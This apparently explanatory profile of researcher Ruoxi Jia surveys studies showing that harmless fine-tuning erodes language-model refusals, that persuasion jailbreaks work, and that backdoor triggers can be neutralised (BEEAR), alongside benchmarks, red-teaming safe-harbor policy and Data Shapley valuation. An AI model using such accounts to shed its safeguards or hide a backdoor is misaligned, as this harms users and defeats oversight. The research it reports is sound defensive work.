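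Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, studied what happens inside the model. In their tests, 100 harmless examples were enough to raise the rate of harmful answers from near zero to as much as 85.7%. An earlier theory was that a few unusual examples that pull against safety training cause the damage. Guo and colleagues compared the examples that pulled hardest against safety training with those that pulled least and with a random selection, and all three groups did similar damage.

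They then converted the model's internal state at each layer into the words it was most likely to produce at that point. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusing a harmful request still grew through the layers, but the signal for complying grew earlier and became stronger. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal phrase cut harmful answers by 50% without changing the weights. The model had kept much of what it needed to refuse, but this no longer determined its answer. This result fits Qi's finding about the first few words and is hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning erases safety training.

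### How far newer defences hold

Restoring refusals should be easy if the knowledge is still there, and Jia and her co-authors found that it can be. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) began by confirming that the 2023 problem persisted in newer models. Training on harmless database queries raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to 12.4% in GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, and from 1.5% to 18.5% in Llama 3.1 8B. In the Llama model, training on school mathematics problems raised the rate to 7.6%, while training on dialogue summaries raised it to 30.9%. A different automated judge scored these answers, so the figures are not directly comparable with those from 2023.

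The team then trained each damaged model on one more example, a request to get around security checks followed by a short refusal. Ten passes over this example brought the Llama model's rate down to 0% in all three cases and barely affected its performance on the new task. GPT-4.1's rate also returned to 0%, although OpenAI's service required at least ten examples. Mistral 7B's rate, which was 23.6% before any fine-tuning, fell only to 16–19%. The method restores roughly the safety a model started with, so it can't make a poorly aligned model safe.

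One example works because different refusals change the weights in much the same way. Zhang and colleagues found that the main directions of change from a single general refusal overlapped strongly with those from a set of 256. Timing probably explains why hundreds of refusals had achieved so little in 2023. The earlier team mixed them into a much larger data set that was pulling the model towards compliance, while Zhang and colleagues added theirs at the end, when no other data competed with it.

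This is a practical remedy for a company that wants a model to stay safe after fine-tuning, but it doesn't stop someone who downloads a model to remove its safeguards. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested 21 open models and found that all of them could be made harmful while keeping most of their abilities. Harmless fine-tuning still weakened safeguards too. Some defences built into the model beforehand gave partial protection, but none withstood the full range of attacks without a serious loss of ability.

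### Better tests of refusal

The 330 requests from the fine-tuning study became a public benchmark, HEx-PHI, and members of the same team later built larger ones. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) measures which unsafe requests a model refuses. It has 440 requests spread evenly over 44 topics, along with versions in other languages, dialects and writing styles. Its main practical result is that a small model trained to judge answers can score them about as accurately as a model the size of GPT-4, with much less computation. Jia and Mittal both co-wrote the paper.

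*AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), on which Jia also worked with Dawn Song, tests models on 314 kinds of risk drawn from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. The team grouped these risks into 45 categories and checked how well three earlier benchmarks, including HEx-PHI, covered them. For 21 of the 45, at most one of the three had any coverage. A model could therefore do well on the earlier benchmarks without being tested on many of the risks that concern regulators.

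*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) credits AIR-Bench with this close link to regulation but criticises its use of single requests. Real users can rephrase a question or build up to it over a long conversation. The score also doesn't translate into a probability of harm once a model is in use.

In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024), Zeng, Shi, Jia, Diyi Yang of Stanford and others showed that everyday users can overcome a model's refusals through ordinary persuasion. The paper won a Best Social Impact Paper Award at ACL 2024, a major conference on language processing.

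### Backdoors in language models

A model can pass all these tests and still have a backdoor. I-BAU, the group's defence for image models, searched for a harmful pattern of pixels. Text is harder to search because a trigger could be any combination of words anywhere in a message, and the harmful behaviour could take many forms.

*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) counters backdoors in language models without searching for the words that trigger them. Zeng, Jia and their co-authors, including Tran Huynh, another of Jia's doctoral students, found that different triggers shift a model's internal representation of text in a similar way. Their method alternates between finding a shift that produces unwanted behaviour and training the model to behave safely despite it. It reduced the success rate of backdoors that unlock general harmful behaviour from over 95% to below 1%, without making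 the model less helpful.

The defender doesn't need to know the trigger but must supply examples of safe and unwanted behaviour. These are easy to supply when the unwanted behaviour is answering plainly harmful requests, but harder when the backdoor has a purpose nobody has thought of.

### Policy positions

Jia has put her name to several policy proposals with other researchers, but these are collective positions and may not reflect her own view on every point. When she speaks for herself, in her 2020 article and the Virginia Tech interviews, her main concerns are paying people for data and protecting that data from attack.

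The fine-tuning study's seven authors all signed a 2024 Stanford HAI policy brief, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning*. Policymakers were then debating whether open models, whose weights anyone can download, needed stricter rules than closed ones. The brief argues that this distinction matters less once customers can fine-tune a closed model, and that policymakers should concentrate on how people use models and on reducing the risks. The main objection is that a closed provider keeps more control because it can screen training data, add refusals, test the result and withdraw the model, none of which is possible after someone has downloaded the weights. The 2023 study acknowledges that more safeguards are available for closed models.

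Jia, Zeng and Henderson are among the 23 authors dblp lists for *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024). Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. AI companies' terms of service often forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so researchers who test those safeguards risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. The authors ask companies to promise not to sue or suspend people who do safety research in good faith and responsibly disclose their findings. They consider companies' own research access programmes inadequate because the companies decide who gets in.

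People with bad intentions could claim the same protection, because a harmful request looks the same whether it comes from a researcher or a criminal. The proposal would therefore protect only those who follow agreed rules, and let independent bodies such as universities help decide who qualifies. This works better for lawsuits than for suspensions, because a court can examine someone's conduct afterwards, but a company may have to decide whether to block an account while the requests are still arriving.

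*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) has 25 authors, including Qi, Huang, Jia, Mittal and Henderson. Broadly, safety work tries to prevent a system from causing harm, often by accident, while security work assumes a deliberate attacker. The two fields developed separately and use some of the same words differently. Qi, Huang and colleagues argue that managing AI risks requires both perspectives, and they propose shared definitions. The fine-tuning study illustrates why both are needed. Testing a model after fine-tuning protects a careful company from an accident, but a model with a deliberately planted backdoor may pass the same test.

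Few people would disagree that both matter, but the proposal's weakness is that it gives little guidance when they conflict. Publishing the details of a flaw helps other researchers make models safer, but it also helps attackers. When the fine-tuning team faced this choice in 2023, they published their results and planned to release their code, but withheld their deliberately harmful training examples and restricted access to their test questions.

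## Data valuation for language models, honours and present role, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 Jia and Jiachen T. Wang, by then Mittal's doctoral student at Princeton, published two papers on Data Shapley. One showed that its most common practical use can fail, and the other reduced the computation it requires enough to apply it to a language model. According to Wang's CV, Song and Jia had mentored him on data valuation in the summer of 2020, when he was a remote visiting student at Berkeley, and he spent the following summer as Jia's research assistant at Virginia Tech.

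### When Data Shapley picks the wrong data

Many people use Data Shapley to choose training data rather than to decide payments. They rank the data by Shapley value and keep the highest-ranked examples. Some studies had found that this worked much better than choosing at random, and others that it worked no better. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain the disagreement in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*. Jia is a co-author, as is James Zou, who had published the other founding version of Data Shapley in 2019.

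The problem shows up with only three contributors. In an example adapted from the paper, a test covers three diseases equally, and a model gets a third of the marks for each disease in its training data. In the first case, three hospitals each have records of a different disease. In the second, hospitals 1 and 2 each have records of the same two diseases, and hospital 3 has records of the third.

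| Hospitals supplying data | Score, first case | Score, second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 alone, or 2 alone | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 alone | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 with either 1 or 2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Every hospital has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases. In the second case, hospital 1 adds 2/3 if it joins before hospital 2 and nothing if it joins after, which averages to 1/3, and hospital 3 always adds 1/3. A developer who can afford data from only two hospitals should include hospital 3, but the equal Shapley values don't show this.

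The same thing happens on a larger scale. With twenty contributors, twenty Shapley values summarise the scores of more than a million groups, so many different utility functions produce the same values. Wang and colleagues prove a limit on any procedure that uses only Shapley values to decide which of two data sets is better. Its worst-case accuracy when the first set is at least as good, plus its worst-case accuracy when the second is better, can't exceed 1, which is the total a coin toss achieves. The result also applies to the remove-one method and to Data Banzhaf, which Wang and Jia had invented.

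This is a worst case over every conceivable utility function, and many real ones are better behaved. Ranking by Shapley value gives the best possible data set of every size if the utility function has the form

$$U(S) = f\Big(w_0 + \sum_{i\in S} w_i\Big)$$

where each data point $i$ has a fixed weight $w_i$ and $f$ never decreases. Some common classifiers fit this form when the test is a single item. The second hospital case does not. Hospital 3 scores less than hospital 2 on its own, so it would need a smaller weight, but it adds more to hospital 1 than hospital 2 does, so it would also need a larger one. The formula has no room for data whose usefulness depends on what the developer already has.

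Data Shapley also works when a data set mixes good and bad examples. If replacing a bad example with a good one never lowers the score, Data Shapley ranks the good examples above the bad ones. This explains why the method had done well at finding mislabelled examples.

The experiments, mainly with a simple classifier called logistic regression, fit this account. The team deliberately mislabeled some of the training data and compared Data Shapley's choices with up to 50,000 random subsets of each size. When no labels were changed, Data Shapley did about as well as an average random subset and much worse than the best one. When many labels were wrong, it came close to the best random subset or beat it. Data Shapley is therefore reasonable for removing bad data but poor at choosing among good data.

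Wang and colleagues also propose a check for developers to run before trusting the ranking. It fits the formula above to the scores used in the Shapley estimate and measures how much of their variation the formula does not explain. Data Shapley usually selected data well when the fit was close, but its results were unpredictable when the fit was poor. The check is less reliable for comparing data from different fields. It also reuses scores from tens of thousands of trained models (40,000 in these experiments), and training that many large language models would be impractical.

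### Valuing data one training step at a time

In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) remove the need for retraining. They object to retraining because it takes a lot of computation and because it measures what a piece of data contributes on average to the models a training procedure might produce, while a company may want to know what the data contributed to the model it sells.

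A neural network learns in many small steps. At step $t$ it takes a batch of examples, $B_t$. Each example has a gradient, which is the direction in which changing the weights $w_t$ would most increase the error, or loss, on that example. The step moves the weights a short distance in the opposite direction to the sum of these gradients. The new method treats each step as a separate game in which the players are the examples in the batch. The score of a group $S$ is how far the loss on a trusted validation example, $v$, would fall if only that group's gradients moved the weights:

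$$U_t(S)=\ell(w_t,v)-\ell\Big(w_t-\eta_t\sum_{z\in S}\nabla\ell(w_t,z),\;v\Big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $\nabla\ell$ its gradient and $\eta_t$ the size of the step. Because the step is small, a straight-line approximation is accurate enough:

$$U_t(S)\approx \eta_t\sum_{z\in S}\nabla\ell(w_t,v)\cdot\nabla\ell(w_t,z)$$

In this form each example adds a fixed amount, whoever else is in the group. The order of joining no longer matters, so an example's Shapley value is simply its own term in the sum. Since Shapley values for separate tasks add up, the method then sums over the steps:

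$$s_z\approx\sum_{t:\,z\in B_t}\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(w_t,v)\cdot\nabla\ell(w_t,z)$$

Suppose a model has two weights, the step size is 0.1 and the validation gradient is (2, 1). A training example with gradient (1, 1) gets a score of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, because training on it also reduces the loss on the validation example. One with gradient (−1, 0) gets −0.2. Together they reduce the validation loss by about 0.1.

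The formula itself was not new. Wang and colleagues point out that it matches an idealized version of an earlier score called TracIn, so their contribution here was to show that this score is a Shapley value. They also derive a more accurate version, which adds a second term for each step:

$$-\frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\,\nabla\ell(w_t,z)^{\top}H_t\sum_{z'\in B_t}\nabla\ell(w_t,z')$$

where $H_t$ describes how the validation loss curves. If a batch contains many near-copies of an example, this term lowers the value of each, which goes some way towards the redundancy problem in the hospital example. It covers only examples that land in the same batch. In tests on GPT-2, a small OpenAI language model from 2019, the simple approximation of the change in loss at each step was generally within 10% of the true figure and the refined one within 4%.

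### Making it cheap

Ordinary training computes only the combined gradient of a batch. Computing each example's gradient separately would slow training by a factor of at least the batch size. The team avoided this by adapting a shortcut from differential privacy research, a field in which Wang, Jia and Mittal had already worked together.

In a simple layer of a network, an example's gradient is the product of two vectors that training computes anyway. One is the layer's input, $a$, and the other, $b$, measures how the loss responds to the layer's output. The product of two examples' gradients then reduces to

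$$(a_1\cdot a_2)\,(b_1\cdot b_2)$$

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each gradient has a million entries, but this calculation needs only about 2,000 multiplications. The validation example goes through the network along with the training batch, so the method needs no extra pass.

On a single graphics processor, training with the simple version took almost the same time as ordinary training. The refined version took about twice as long. Both were more than 30 times as fast as calculating every gradient separately.

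### Harmful data and copyright

The team trained GPT-2 on a version of the Pile without copyrighted material. The Pile is a public collection of text that its creators had already filtered several times. In a random portion of about 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words), roughly 16% of the passages had negative values. When the team removed those passages and trained again, the model needed about 25% fewer steps to reach the same test loss.

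Some of the removed text was plainly poor, but some may only have differed from the validation text, so a negative value doesn't prove that a passage is bad for every purpose. Calculating the values also takes a full training run before there is any saving, so a developer who trains only one model would lose overall, while one who trains several on the same cleaned data could gain.

Values also changed during training, which a method that uses only the finished model can't detect. With mathematical text as the validation data, general web pages helped for the first few steps, then became harmful, and later had almost no effect. Scientific papers contributed most. Wang and colleagues suggest that general text teaches the basics of language early on and matters less once the model is learning a specialist subject.

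The copyright experiment tested whether a passage can contribute to text that doesn't copy it. The team had GPT-4 rewrite training passages to different degrees and used the rewrites as validation examples. For each rewrite, they ranked about 320,000 training passages by value and looked for the original in the ranking. For comparison, they also ranked the passages by how many words they shared with the rewrite.

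| New text | Original's average rank, refined Data Shapley | Original's average rank, shared words |
|---|---|---|
| Partly identical | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 32 | 1.6 |
| Different text on a similar topic | 142 | 20,917 |

In one case the original was a Wikipedia passage about a Malaysian band, and the new text was a story about a violinist who takes up jazz. Wang and colleagues conclude that the owners of training data should be compensated even when a model's output doesn't resemble their work.

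The experiment supports a weaker claim, that the original helped more than almost any other passage. It ranked 142nd out of 320,000, but it may still have helped only a little, since perhaps no single passage matters much. Copyright also generally protects how a work expresses something, not its topic. The result is therefore more useful for designing a payment scheme than for suing for infringement.

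### Limits and recognition

The developer has to choose the validation data before training starts. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) call this a key limitation in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, a companion paper that Jia also co-wrote. A developer who saved copies of the model during training could approximate the calculation afterwards. The shortcut also assumes a basic form of gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with a more elaborate form called Adam. The team treats the basic form as a stand-in for Adam, and this worked in its experiments.

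The definition also limits the values to describing the run that took place. Each step's calculation starts from weights that all the earlier data helped shape, so the values don't show how a model would have turned out if an example had been missing from the beginning.

ICLR (2025) announced on April 23, 2025 that the paper had won an Outstanding Paper Honorable Mention. The committee started from 36 papers that had very high review scores or a recommendation from the organizers, and chose three for full awards and three for honorable mentions. According to Wang, the conference had received more than 11,000 submissions.

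### From valuing data to choosing it

If a developer can value each example during training, it can also choose examples then. *GREATS* (2024), by Wang, Jia and others, does this by selecting the model's data afresh at every step. *OPUS* (2026), by other researchers, pursues the same idea and contrasts it with filtering the data once in advance, which doesn't account for what the model has already learned. At each step, OPUS scores a pool of candidate texts against the model's current state and trains on a fixed fraction of them.

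*Convex Dataset Valuation for Post-Training* (2026), also by other researchers, compared ways of choosing data to adapt a model to languages such as Danish, Marathi and Thai. Methods based on repeated retraining gave the best average results in one set of tests but required far too much computation for regular use. A method called KMM came close with about a hundredth of the computation. Adding KMM to methods that used only gradients consistently improved them, so gradients, though easy to compare, evidently miss something about which data sets work well.

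Jia has also returned to the question of payment, as first author of *A Sustainable Machine Learning Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*. She takes a side in the title, which she had not done in her 2020 article. Wang's CV lists the paper among the position papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Her co-authors include Song, Xiong, Wang and Kang.

Jia has also continued her safety research. She was last author of *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), which appeared at ICLR 2026 and is cited in *Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents* (2026). The paper is about jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. The work aims to build a "dictionary" of jailbreaks that helps defend against attacks nobody has seen before. Tran Huynh now also works on the security of AI agents, according to her Virginia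 Tech profile.

### University honours

In 2025 Virginia Tech gave Jia its Early Career Scholarly Impact Award, which goes to at most three faculty members a year and comes with $2,000. The university credited her with 88 papers, 19 of them from 2024, and more than $3.7 million in research funding.

Jia received two more honours in 2026, one of them the University Award for Excellence in Graduate Academic Advising. In her statement for Virginia Tech's *2026 Advising Award Winners*, she wrote that she tries to help students "discover a version of themselves they never realized was possible" rather than mould them. She described students who arrive unsure of their abilities and years later mentor undergraduates who publish at major AI conferences.

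The other was a Faculty Fellow award, which the university presented at a dean's breakfast on May 4. Virginia Tech's *Congratulations, Dean's Award Recipients!* also lists Ming Jin, her longtime co-author, as a Faculty Fellow.

### Who has adopted the work?

The strongest claims about Jia's practical influence come from people with a reason to promote it. In nominating her for the 2025 award, Rose Hu described influence well beyond Amazon Alexa. Hu wrote that major banks had adopted Jia's approach to data valuation and that OpenAI had added safety measures because of Jia's findings. She also wrote that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had incorporated Jia's research into its AI Risk Management Framework and cited it in guidance on the misuse of foundation models.

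Hu names no bank, safety measure or section of a NIST document in the passage the university published. Other facts make some of her claims plausible but don't confirm them. Amazon funded several of Jia's projects, including one on choosing which data to acquire, but a grant doesn't show that Alexa used the results. The fine-tuning team told OpenAI about its findings before publication, so the company could have acted on them. NIST published its framework in January 2023, before the fine-tuning study existed, so Hu presumably meant either Jia's earlier work or a later supplement to the framework.

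The citation for the 2026 fellowship also says that Jia's research has influenced "emerging legislation on AI safety". This is the hardest claim to assess because the citation names no law or bill.

Wang states in his CV that Google has integrated the one-run method into its data work for frontier AI. He was a student researcher there from March 2025 to May 2026, working on data for the Gemini models, so he was well placed to know, but he is also describing the success of his own paper. Jia claims more broadly on her homepage that her work has influenced practice at companies such as Amazon and Google.

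Wang also reports two uses outside large companies. The appliedAI Institute has included Data Banzhaf and LAVA in its open-source software, and PISTIS, an EU-funded project to build a data-trading platform, adopted his and Jia's 2023 note on nearest-neighbour valuation in its technical design. Readers can easily check the software claim in the public code, but the code doesn't show how many people use the methods.

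Her influence on other researchers is better documented. In 2026 the teams led by Springer, Guo and Hossain were still investigating how fine-tuning makes language models less safe, a problem Jia and her co-authors had reported in 2023.

### Present position

A 2026 copy of Jia's homepage, which lists the Faculty Fellow award, gives her title as assistant professor in the Bradley Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering. She still directs the ReDS Lab. dblp has a separate entry for another Ruoxi Jia, at the University of Southern California, whose papers are easy to confuse with hers.

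Jia now calls much of her research "data intelligence". It covers working out how training data shapes a model's behaviour, changing the data to make the model more capable or better aligned, and protecting the whole process from manipulation. She is still recruiting students and postdocs.
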